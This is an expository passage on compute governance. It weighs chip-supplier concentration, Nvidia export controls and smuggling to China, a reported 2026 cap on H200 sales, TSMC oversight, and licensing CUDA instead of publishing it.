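Some people who want tighter control of AI see an advantage in having few chip suppliers. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators, physical objects that a seller can count and trace. A government can therefore set conditions for a handful of suppliers instead of inspecting every AI developer. Researchers call this approach compute governance. Narechania and Sitaraman similarly suggest that a law holding cloud and model companies responsible for dangerous uses could push them to screen their customers, although the cost of compliance might keep new companies out.

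Export controls already work this way, but smugglers still get Nvidia's chips into China. The controls also rely on a private company to vet its customers and turn some away. Worstall quotes and ridicules a commentator who objects that Nvidia "gets to decide who gets chips for what", a quasi-regulatory role that the commentator believes belongs to the public. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that companies this wealthy will use their money to weaken the rules meant to control them. Brookings counts chips among the essential AI capabilities that a few companies increasingly control, and urges governments to act before that control becomes harder to undo.

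Governments can oversee AI chips effectively even when several companies design them. In March 2026, US officials were considering limiting each Chinese buyer to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and AMD's comparable chips would have counted towards the limit, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). One rule could therefore cover two competing sellers. Nearly all accelerators rely on TSMC's technology, so officials could also monitor TSMC while several designers competed to use its foundry.

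The two goals conflict more over CUDA. If Nvidia published its source code, Huawei could use it to make its own chips more attractive to developers, and no export rule could reverse the release. A licence could instead exclude sanctioned companies and require licensees to keep the code confidential. It would help fewer competitors than publication, but the Commerce and Defense departments would have less reason to oppose it.
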